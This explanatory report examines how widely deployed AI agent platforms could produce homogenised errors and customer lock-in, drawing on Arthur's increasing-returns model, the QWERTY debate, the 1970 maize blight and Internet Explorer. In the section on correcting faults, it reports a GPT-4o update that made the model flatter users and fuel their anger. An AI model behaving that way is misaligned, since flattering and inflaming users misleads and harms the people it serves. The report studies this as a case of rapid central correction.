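# Homogenisation and lock-in from widely deployed AI agent platforms

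## What agent platforms are, and what homogenisation and lock-in mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. While a chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid bill, an agent can open the mailbox, find the bill, check it against the order and queue the payment. Most deployers (the organisations that put agents to work) use an agent platform instead of building the whole system themselves. An agent platform is a product that includes a model or a choice of models, the software around the model, connections to other programs, and controls over what the agent may do.

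Homogenisation is growing similarity in the outputs, decisions or methods of separate users. Lock-in occurs when a user stays with a supplier because the burden of leaving would outweigh the benefit of a better alternative. Both matter for agents because so few companies supply the underlying models. The AI Agent Index surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Its notes, *Further Details*, report that most relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and some Chinese developers ran their own models. These findings are based on a count of products, so they don't show market share.

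### One invoice agent, layer by layer

Microsoft offers an agent that handles incoming invoices inside Business Central, its business-management software. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, a background program monitors a designated mailbox for PDF invoices. The agent extracts the details and looks for the vendor in the company's records. If it finds none, it can propose a new vendor record, which stays blocked until someone with the authority unblocks it. The agent then drafts the invoice, which a human supervisor can correct, and turns the draft into a purchase invoice in the company's books.

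Any such product relies on a model, which turns an invoice page into a vendor name, an amount, a tax line and a guess at the account to charge. If the model goes offline, invoices pile up. The product also depends on the model in a less obvious way, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of the chains of companies behind AI products, that software written around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another.

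The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness. In the invoice case, the harness determines the order of the steps, what the model sees, which actions wait for approval, and what happens when a page fails to load. It can also make a large difference to how well the agent performs. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of mobile-app programming in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The sixfold ratio deserves little weight, because it compares one task with six and the test did not equalise computing budgets. But the harness also made a difference on hard tasks in reproducing published research, where GPT-4o scored 6.7% in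 a general-purpose harness and 21.5% in one written for such tasks.

Replacing only the model or only the harness is awkward because the two are fitted to each other. Gertler and colleagues note that developers do the final training of some models with a particular harness. Harnesses also contain workarounds for one model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so engineers added resets to the harness. Such workarounds can become unnecessary as models improve, and a deployer that replaces only the model may still be running them.

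Deployers often cannot inspect this layer at all. The Payables Agent's instructions are in its code, and Microsoft states that users cannot see them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service on which the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent.

The agent must also be connected to the mailbox, the ledger, the vendor list and perhaps the bank, and someone has to build and test each connection. Open protocols now make some of that work reusable, but they don't transfer everything that makes an agent useful. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, gives the example of a procurement agent, whose usefulness comes from its supplier connectors, its routines for exceptions, its permissions and its history of completed tasks. A second platform may be able to read the same messages, but its operator may still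 have no reason to trust the agent's record on the first.

Memory and permissions are parts of the harness, but their contents come from the deployer. After a year, a finance department's agent might remember that one vendor always puts freight on a separate line and that another's invoices belong to two departments. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) treats such accumulated memory as a switching cost, since a user who leaves must teach the new system everything again. The paper is about consumers, and nobody has yet tested its claim about market concentration, but a finance department that switched platforms would face much the same re-teaching.

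Permissions are another source of dependence. Microsoft explains that the Payables Agent has its own user identity so that the audit trail shows which entries it made. A replacement would need its own identity and access rights, and probably new approval from the security team and the auditors.

People make up the outermost layer. Some review the drafts and others unblock new vendors, while the clerks who once typed in invoices have moved to other work or left. A company could cancel its subscription in an afternoon, then find that nobody remembers how to process invoices by hand.

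### Four conditions that come apart

Dependence at one layer is weak evidence of dependence at the others. People often use one word for several conditions, four of which need separate names.

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. Suppose one supplier runs the invoice agents of eight companies in ten, and its agents turn PDFs into standard files that any rival's agent could also produce. The market is very concentrated, but customers are not locked in because they could all switch within days. If the supplier also offers a choice of models, and customers write their own rules for doubtful cases, their decisions need not be alike either.

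Homogenisation can arise without a dominant supplier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies and model designs, so a deployer who buys from a rival supplier for diversity may get less of it than expected.

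The 33% baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects it for a related reason, that models favour certain positions in a list of options, and applies a stricter test to GPT-4.1 and several Claude models. The models shared some confident wrong answers, but the result, based on 46 questions, was not statistically significant. That sample is too small to overturn the larger study, but the paper gives a reason to treat the gap between 33% and 60% as an upper estimate of how much agreement comes from similarities between the models rather than from the questions themselves.

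The harm from homogenisation also depends on what becomes similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined programming contests on the site Kaggle and concluded that AI assistants appear to standardise code style and implementation, while approaches to the problem stay diverse. For example, many more programmers began using 42 as the "seed" for a random-number generator, which is harmless in itself. Identical wording in invoice agents' approval notes would be similarly harmless, but an identical misreading of a tax line would not.

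Lock-in can occur without a dominant supplier or homogenisation. Suppose twenty suppliers each have 5% of the market, and each stores its customers' exception rules in a format that other suppliers' platforms can't read. Every customer is locked in to its supplier, even though agents from different suppliers make quite different mistakes.

A system is entrenched when so many other systems and institutions depend on it that society as a whole cannot change it without unacceptable expense or disruption. For example, every company, bank and tax office might exchange invoices in one open format that dozens of competing agents can read. Any company could change its agent overnight, and the agents might well disagree about which invoices to pay. But if the format had a flaw, no company could abandon it alone, because its trading partners would have to move as well.

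Monoculture, in which most users depend on the same system or component, is a likely cause of homogenisation, and researchers tend to conflate the two. The glossary in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), for example, quotes a definition of "algorithmic monoculture" that describes choices becoming homogeneous, which is the effect. Early homogenisation also need not last. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulated freight market in which AI models choose the carriers, the models' choices were extremely similar on the first day. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices. A simulation cannot show how often real markets would behave that way, but it shows that homogenisation and entrenchment can have separate causes.

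### The chain of concern

The worry is that these conditions could arise in sequence. A few agent platforms spread quickly because they are good and easy to adopt. Their users then share the same faults. For example, the agent might misread credit notes in one common layout and book them as sums to pay. Companies are slow to discover the fault because each sees only a few odd payments and blames the vendor. By then, they have built their connections, memory and staffing around the platform, and replacing it costs more than putting up with the fault.

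Any of the four links can fail. If, for illustration, each has a 70% chance of holding once the ones before it have held, the whole chain holds about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A broken chain can still cause damage. For example, if a thousand companies pay the same wrong invoices for a month, cheap replacement afterwards does not recover the money.

One platform may not come to dominate, because an early leader can lose its lead and deployers can multi-home, meaning use two or more competing suppliers at once. Products built on the same model may not share the same faults either, since the harness results above suggest that a model can behave quite differently in different products. Even where decisions do coincide, the harm is open to dispute. One fear is that if every employer or lender used the same algorithm, some people would be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture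 and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises this risk, and warns against relying on a quick analogy with crops.

Faults in a widely used platform can also be discovered early. The platform gathers complaints from many users in one place, so a fault too rare for any one company to notice may stand out.

Sources disagree most sharply about how hard it is to replace a platform. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can take over the labour of migration, from matching up database fields to testing the new connections. Any lock-in that consisted of that labour would then disappear. Lock-in would remain where users cannot export context, such as a unique history of interactions, or where trading partners refuse to move. On this view, the invoice agent's memory is a strong tie to the platform and its connectors are a weak one. Xie adds that a platform may have its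 own reasons to let customers leave. Outside developers will invest less if they expect the platform to raise fees once they have invested. Because this hurts the platform, offering a credible exit right can pay for itself under some conditions.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), however, models how switching costs weaken the effect of monitoring. A customer who discovers a fault but cannot easily leave has little leverage over the supplier, so the supplier has less reason to fix it. If that is right, lock-in both prolongs the harm and weakens the pressure that might have prevented it.

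### Who can correct a fault

Correction means repairing, restricting, replacing or withdrawing a deployed system after a fault is found. How quickly this happens depends heavily on who controls the process.

A supplier that hosts the model can change it for everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more flattering and more inclined to validate doubts and fuel anger. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, without users having to do anything. The restoration took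 about 24 hours.

Faults in a harness can take longer to pin down. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three separate changes in its coding agent and related products:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
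| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API with their own harness saw none of these faults. Users could also undo the lower reasoning default by changing one setting. Anthropic posted notices telling them this, but most kept the default.

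Correction looks far worse when each user must act, judging by the one large measurement available. Ollama is a program for running AI models on one's own machines. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and recorded 152,137 addresses at which an Ollama server was open to anyone. For each of five security flaws, they identified the servers running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded in place, while between 30% and 65% could no longer be found. Most of the improvement in the overall figures came from new servers running newer software. People who leave a server open to the whole internet are probably careless about updates too, so the upgrade rate among all self-hosting users is likely higher. Users of OpenClaw, an agent harness that people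 run themselves, must also install fixes themselves. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports that a fix for a serious flaw came out in late January 2026 and advises users to install it.

Central control carries its own risk, because a channel that can deliver a repair to everyone overnight can deliver a fault just as quickly. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a deployer may be unaware of a supplier's update and unable to reverse it. They give the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' dictation and another's to predict sepsis from the resulting records. An update makes the transcription software worse at certain medical terms in certain accents, and the sepsis predictions become less accurate as a result. If the hospital buys each product separately, it can replace the sepsis software with a competitor's,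 but the new product may use the same faulty transcripts. If one company supplies everything, that company can repair the fault at its source, but the hospital can reject the transcription software only by giving up the rest of the bundle.

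## How small early leads can turn into dominance

A product has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable, or cheaper, as more people adopt it. A small early lead can then grow, because being ahead helps the leading product attract the next customer. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave economists their standard model of this process.

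### Arthur's model, with numbers

Suppose two platforms, A and B, sell invoice agents. Companies arrive one at a time in random order, choose one platform and keep it. Half prefer A, perhaps because it suits their accounting software, and half prefer B. Each company values its favourite at 10 points more than the other. Each customer a platform already has also adds 0.5 points to its value, say because that customer's complaints led to repairs.

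A company that prefers B therefore compares 10 + 0.5 × (B's customers) with 0.5 × (A's customers), and the two are equal when A is 20 customers ahead. Until then, every company picks the platform it prefers, and A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once A's lead passes 20, even companies that prefer B choose A, and every sale widens the gap. The same happens in reverse if B's lead passes 20. Eventually one platform takes all new customers, but nobody can predict which one.

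On average this takes 400 customers, which is 20 squared. If the lead is 6, for example, the next customer makes it 5 or 7. The squares of those numbers, 25 and 49, average 37, which is one more than 6 squared. The square of the lead therefore grows by an average of one per customer, and it has to reach 400. Markets vary widely, with about half locking in within 300 customers and one in ten needing more than 800.

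The figures assume that a company with no preference between the two offers joins the leader. An online restatement, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, has such companies choose at random instead. Lock-in then requires a lead of 21 and takes a little longer on average.

A lead of 20 after 400 customers means that A has 210 and B has 190. Their market shares, 52.5% and 47.5%, still look close, but in the model A has already won. A platform that is 10 customers ahead, halfway to the barrier, has a 75% chance of winning.

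Doubling the value that each customer adds halves the barrier and cuts the average wait to a quarter. It also makes the outcome depend more on chance. The last column of this table shows this effect for a market in which 55% of companies, instead of half, prefer A.

| Points added by each customer | Lead that locks the market | Average customers until lock-in, with preferences split evenly | A's chance of winning if 55% prefer it |
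|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 1,600 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 88% |

When the feedback is weak, many companies choose according to their own preferences before the market tips, so the product that more companies prefer nearly always wins. People who cite Arthur for the idea that luck determines the winner tend to omit this. Luck matters most when the feedback is strong or preferences are almost evenly split.

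The market may also never tip. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, points out that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. Suppose that only a platform's first 15 customers add value. A's customer base could then give it an advantage of at most 7.5 points over B. B's admirers would give up 10 points by switching, so they never leave.

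### The QWERTY dispute

In the example neither platform is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which one product has more potential than the other, and *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of this literature, reproduces the numbers. At the start, everybody values product A at 10 points and product B at 4. A gains 1 point for every ten people who adopt it, while B would gain 3. With 30 adopters each they would be equal, and with 90 each B would lead by 31 points to 19. But the first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B.

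Economists have mostly used the typewriter to argue about whether this happens in real markets. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the best-known example of an inferior standard that won by accident. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent years rearranging the letters on his machine so that the type bars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and at the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon had designs without the clashing problem, some with more sensible keyboards.

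Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence that it was wrong was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s. They seemed to show that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days.

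In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes the faults in a Navy report that compared it with Dvorak's keyboard. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who took more QWERTY training improved by 28%, from 29 to about 37. But the report took the Dvorak group's starting speed from the first test and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, this difference alone hid almost half of the QWERTY group's improvement. Correcting it would raise that group's gain from about 8 words a minute to less than 16, still short of the Dvorak group's 24. The report's treatment of final speeds also understated the QWERTY group's gain, by an unknown amount, and nobody knows how the Navy chose the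 typists. According to one later account, Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment.

Puffert partly agrees with both sides. Liebowitz and Margolis appear to be right that switching keyboards would cost more than it returned. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%, so keeping QWERTY may cause a modest loss. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught typing. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, without showing that any did so in the years that mattered.

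The debate over QWERTY continues. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite a count in which typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would strike neighbouring type bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was a clever design and part of a deliberate strategy. This refutes the popular story that Sholes set out to slow typists down. It is a weaker objection to David's account, because David also says that Sholes was trying to prevent clashes. In that account, the accident came later, when touch typing became tied to QWERTY just as the reason for the layout was disappearing. QWERTY is fairly good evidence that a standard can persist after its purpose has gone, but poor evidence that markets settle on something much worse than the alternatives.

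Liebowitz and Margolis also object more generally that the owner of a product with more potential can sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. Puffert replies that early on neither buyers nor sellers may know which product will improve faster. The objection bears directly on agents because companies own agent platforms in a way that nobody owned a keyboard layout, and those companies can afford large early losses. A good product is therefore less likely to fail for lack of funding, but a rich company can also buy an early lead for a mediocre product.

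### What could drive the feedback for agents

In the worked example, the 0.5 points per customer came from repairs. Real agent platforms have several possible sources of advantage, some of which grow with each customer, while others only give one supplier a better start.

A network effect exists when each new user makes a product more valuable to the other users, as with telephones. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed such markets formally in the 1980s, and David cites their early work to support the idea that a product can win merely because buyers expect it to. For agents, the direct effect looks weak so far. A company's invoice agent doesn't read PDFs any better when another company buys the same one. This could change if agents start settling invoices with each other and those from the same supplier do so more smoothly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* forecasts that network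 effects will come from trusted outcomes rather than the quantity of work that agents do. An open standard for messages between agents would largely remove the leader's advantage, because customers of a small platform could then reach everyone else.

Connectors and skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, are a more likely source. A platform with many customers attracts outside developers, who write more connectors and skills, and these make the platform useful to more customers. Fideres, an economic consultancy, argued in a 2026 note that such additions, together with staff training, do more to keep businesses on a platform than the quality of the model does. It relies mainly on a comparison with SAP's business software, which companies rarely abandon after years of customisation. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how agent customers behave.

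Connectors that work on several platforms greatly weaken this loop. Suppose in the worked example that each new customer adds 0.5 points to its own platform and 0.4 to the other, because most connectors run on both. Being one customer ahead is then worth only 0.1 points. The barrier rises from 20 to 100, and the average wait from 400 customers to 10,000, which may be more than the market contains. Agents that take over the labour of migration, a possibility Fideres also raises, would weaken the loop too.

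Platform owners can also deter developers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in April 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic was building up its own coding agent at the time. Developers who fear the same treatment have a reason to write for more than one platform.

People often describe learning from use as a loop in which customers' tasks and corrections improve an agent, and the better agent wins more customers. This feedback would be powerful if it worked that way. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, lists such data loops among the risks to competition but doesn't measure their strength. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* contrasts today's models, whose knowledge dates from their training, with future models that will learn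 continually from the results of their actions. Until such models arrive, suppliers have to turn records of use into improvements through new training or changes to the harness.

An agent's memory of one customer's vendors helps the supplier keep that customer, but gives other companies no reason to sign up. Only lessons that the supplier can pass on to all its customers act like Arthur's 0.5 points. The benefit of these lessons probably levels off, since an agent learns less from its thousandth credit note than from its tenth. Rivals can also copy many improvements once they see them.

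Bundling works without a feedback loop. A company that already sells office software can add an agent to the subscription and give it better access to documents and email than outsiders get. According to Fideres, Microsoft's assistant Copilot has deep, live access to Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants can do little more than read the contents of those programs. Fideres relies partly on Microsoft's own comparison page, which may overstate the gap.

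Arthur's model shows how much such a head start matters. If A's bundle adds 4 points for every customer, companies that prefer A do so by 14 points, while those that prefer B do so by only 6. A then needs a lead of 12 customers to lock in the market and B needs 28, so A has a 70% chance of winning if both start with no customers. If the bundle adds more than 10 points, A is certain to win because every company picks it from the start.

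Cloud services are a less exclusive kind of bundle. Amazon and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their clouds, and Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A business that buys agents through its cloud provider therefore becomes more dependent on that provider, but not necessarily on one model. The OECD adds that security worries could push customers towards suppliers that sell agents and their protection together. Competition authorities can restrict bundling, but this may take years.

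Defaults are the options people get if they do nothing. Meta has put its own assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and rivals cannot connect to those services without its permission. Fideres reports that Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures on Meta over WhatsApp. It is less clear how strongly defaults affect the choice of an agent. The Claude Code users who kept its lower reasoning default were making a much smaller decision than choosing a supplier. A finance department will usually compare offers before it lets an agent handle its payments. Defaults probably matter more for consumers, and for employees who use whatever assistant is already on their screens.

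Spending on computing could reinforce an early lead. Revenue from customers pays for chips and data centres, and these allow better models or lower prices, which attract more customers. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies had $400 billion in capital spending in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026, though this covers much more than agents. The cycle favours the leader only if money goes to whoever is ahead, and so far investors have also funded challengers trying to catch up. The leading developers have not been able to keep prices high either. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

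Falling prices may shift competition from models to applications. Brookings argues that model developers need revenue from applications to justify their spending on computing, and are therefore moving into coding, legal and financial products. There they can use connectors, bundles and customers' accumulated work, which are harder to copy than a good model.

### Where Arthur's assumptions fail

In Arthur's model, adopters choose one product, keep it for good and judge it by returns that change only with the number of users. Each of these assumptions can fail for companies that deploy agents.

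A company that uses A for its invoices and B for writing software adds one customer to each and leaves the lead unchanged. If half of all companies did this, the average wait before lock-in in the worked example would double from 400 to 800, so by that arithmetic alone, multi-homing delays lock-in but doesn't prevent it. Its larger effect is that a company can shift work between its two suppliers. In Arthur's model nobody ever leaves, so a lead past the barrier can only grow, but a real platform can lose customers. Brookings observes that an application developer who loses access to one company's model can turn to an equally capable one elsewhere, or to a cheap open model from China. The first option would disappear if every supplier shut out competing applications.

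Jumps in model quality change the values that Arthur holds fixed. The OECD finds that a model usually stays among the best available for its price for only a few months. Suppose A leads by 30 customers, which is past the barrier. Companies that prefer B now choose A, because A's larger customer base is worth 15 points to them and their preference for B is worth only 10. If B releases a model worth 6 points more than A's, these companies choose B again, while companies that prefer A stay with A, so either platform could still come to dominate.

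But B needs a bigger jump as A's lead grows. At a lead of 100 customers, B's new model would have to be worth more than 40 points to win back even the customers who favour B. Fideres describes the best model's advantage over the next best as typically narrow and short-lived. Jumps of that size can repeatedly disrupt a young market but have little effect on one where a platform has spent years gaining connectors and customers.

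A better model also doesn't necessarily bring customers to its developer's own platform. If A is a cloud service that sells several companies' models, it can offer B's new model within weeks, and its customers can switch models without leaving A. The company with the best model could then keep changing while A's lead as a platform continued to grow.

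## How fast earlier technology monocultures formed and how they ended

Past cases show roughly how many years a platform needs to take over a market, which Arthur's model can't do because it measures time in customers. The table covers four software products and one crop, maize bred with a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. An empty cell means no good figure exists or the dominance hasn't ended.

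| Technology | Share of what | Introduced | Half | About four fifths | What ended or weakened it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize with Texas cytoplasm | US maize crop | About 1950 | 1960s | By 1970 | Leaf blight, then a return to an older way of making seed | Two years, 1970 to 1972 |
| Microsoft's MS-DOS, then Windows | Operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs | 1981 | | By about 1989 | Smartphones (Windows still leads on PCs) | About 28 years, until Android passed Windows in web use |
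| Internet Explorer | Web browsing | 1995 | 1998 | About 2000 | Firefox, then Chrome | Six years, from a peak in 2004 to under half in 2010 |
| Chromium browser engine | Web browsing on desktop computers | 2008 | About 2015 | About 2022 | | |
| Android | Smartphones sold worldwide | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | | |

The time from first product to a four-fifths share was about five years for Internet Explorer and Android, at most eight for Microsoft's operating systems, about 14 for Chromium and up to 20 for the maize.

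These speeds are only loosely comparable. The Android figures come from the research firm Gartner, which counts phones sold, and sales shift well before the mix of phones in use does. The browser figures come from firms that count website visits, chiefly StatCounter for the years since 2009. The Chromium dates come from adding the shares of Chrome, Edge and Opera, and could be off by a year or so. The Microsoft figure comes from the US government's antitrust case, in which Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found in 1999 that the company had held over 90% of the market in every year of the previous decade. That share includes MS-DOS, the text-based system on which early versions of Windows ran.

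### The maize blight of 1970

A maize plant carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top and its female flowers further down. Seed companies sell hybrids, which are crosses between two inbred lines, because hybrids yield more. To make them, a company plants the two lines in neighbouring rows and removes the tassels from one line, so that only the other can pollinate it. Detasseling by hand is laborious. Machines are quicker but also tear off leaves, and *Development of a novel recessive genetic male sterility system* reports losses of up to 40% of the potential seed yield from this damage.

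Texas cytoplasm saved seed companies the labour of detasseling, which mattered because their margins were thin. Maize with this type of cytoplasm, the material of a cell outside its nucleus, produces no working pollen. The hybrid's other parent supplied a gene that restored fertility, so the plants in farmers' fields pollinated normally. Companies were already using the method commercially for field maize by 1959, according to Duvick's *The use of cytoplasmic male-sterility in hybrid seed production*. Breeders knew of other sources of male sterility but preferred the Texas one because it didn't break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*.

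Farmers chose maize hybrids for their yield and had no say in which cytoplasm they carried. By the 1960s most maize in the Corn Belt, the main growing region of the Midwest, came from Texas-cytoplasm lines, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that these lines made up 85% to 90% of the crop in 1970, while other accounts give 80% or 85%. The hybrids otherwise differed a good deal, since companies bred them from many inbred lines, but a farmer who bought from three companies to spread the risk would probably still have planted the same cytoplasm from all three.

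The shared component had a defect that nobody had looked for when breeders adopted it. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that the gene that made the plants sterile also made them more susceptible to one race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Until then, American growers had regarded the blight as a minor disease.

*Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle 2001, a chapter from a 1985 book) recounts that two plant breeders in the Philippines had warned in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was ravaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm. Donald Duvick, who worked for the largest American seed company, replied that nobody in the United States had seen these hybrids suffer more than others, and suggested that the Philippine environment was to blame. Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested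 the same lines in 1963 and found no difference either, though he never published the result. His test couldn't have revealed the problem because he didn't have the new race of the fungus.

Another warning came from Wisconsin, where a seed producer noticed odd symptoms in 1967. The cause was a different fungus, but when Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and those with normal cytoplasm were resistant. In the autumn of 1968, Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade asked him, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" One large company, Funk Brothers, switched back at about that time after noticing that the popular hybrids were getting more vulnerable, but the others kept using Texas cytoplasm.

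Hooker's group isolated the new race from an Illinois field in September 1969. By then the companies had already harvested the seed for 1970.

The blight appeared in southern Florida in February 1970. By 18 June it covered all of Florida, most of Mississippi and southern Alabama. Wind carried the spores north to fields already planted, and in warm, wet weather the fungus produced a new generation about every ten days. The US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest on 1 August. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. It did less harm in the western Corn Belt, where there was a drought.

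Bauer puts the shortfall at about 700 million bushels out of a forecast 4.8 billion, or 15%, including losses from drought. Pataky (2020) reports that yield per acre fell 16% from the year before, mostly because of the blight. Doyle gives the loss as both over a billion bushels and 15%, which are hard to reconcile. The cost was about $1 billion at the time, which *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) converts to about $8 billion today. Some southern states lost more than half their crop. Consumers hardly noticed because the country had large grain reserves, but Doyle quotes a biologist as saying that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize.

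Seed companies grew resistant seed over the winter in places such as Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Doyle estimates that they had enough new seed for about 23% of the 1971 crop. Shike puts it at about half, including partially resistant seed. Companies stretched the supply with blends and sold susceptible seed in cooler, drier states. Some farmers paid two or three times the going price on a black market, and someone hijacked a truckload of seed. Few buyers had previously had reason to ask about a seed's cytoplasm, but in October 1971 the University of Kentucky (1971) began to require labels showing whether it was normal, Texas or a mixture.

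By the 1972 planting season there was enough resistant seed for everyone. Yields that year were 10% higher than ever before, according to Pataky.

### Why the seed could be replaced so quickly

Farmers already bought new hybrid seed every spring, so they could replace the whole crop without extra purchases, new equipment or new skills. If the same defect had turned up in apple trees, growers would have had to dig up orchards and wait years for fruit.

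The older method was also still available. *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production of Different Sources* (Gracen and Grogan, 1974) describes the cure as a switch to cytoplasm that wasn't male-sterile, which meant detasseling again. Companies could hire teenagers to pull tassels in the summer of 1971, as they had before.

The breeding method also helped. A plant without pollen can't reproduce its own line, so breeders pollinate it from a "maintainer", a line with the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm. *Speed breeding accelerates the conversion of waxy maize inbreds* describes this arrangement in modern seed production. The arrangement implies that a company using Texas cytoplasm routinely had to keep a fertile version of each sterile line. Breeders therefore didn't have to start from nothing, although nobody had planned this as a safeguard against blight.

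The quick recovery in 1971 owed a lot to luck. Most of the corn crop was still at least partly susceptible, and the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt. Bauer judges that the weather did more than the new seed to limit the damage, because a warm, dry spring let farmers plant early and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the disease. With worse weather, the United States might have had two bad harvests in a row, and the recovery would look much less quick.

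Balint-Kurti and Pataky argue that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology, and that textbooks are wrong to treat it as a blunder by breeders. This seems fair about the original decision, because no American test had shown the defect when companies adopted the cytoplasm, and it lowered the cost of seed production. The argument is less convincing for the years after 1968, when Worf and Funk Brothers both had evidence against Texas cytoplasm in particular. Giving it up early would have been expensive for a company whose competitors kept using it. The average price of hybrid seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974, partly because producing seed without the cytoplasm took more work, though inflation was also high in those years.

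### Internet Explorer

Nobody had built anything on top of Texas cytoplasm. Internet Explorer shows what happens when people do build on a dominant product.

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in August 1995. According to estimates in Judge Jackson's findings, Navigator had over 80% of browser use in January 1996 and Internet Explorer had about 5%. By November 1997, the estimates were 55% for Navigator and 36% for Internet Explorer. Internet Explorer's share reached about 50% in 1998, 80% around 2000 and a peak of about 95% in 2004.

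Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, included it in Windows and forbade PC makers to remove it. It also gave AOL, then the largest online service, a place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL made Internet Explorer the browser for its millions of subscribers. Netscape had been charging many of its users and couldn't match any of this. People could still download its browser, but that could take an hour or more over a telephone line, and new PCs already came with a working browser.

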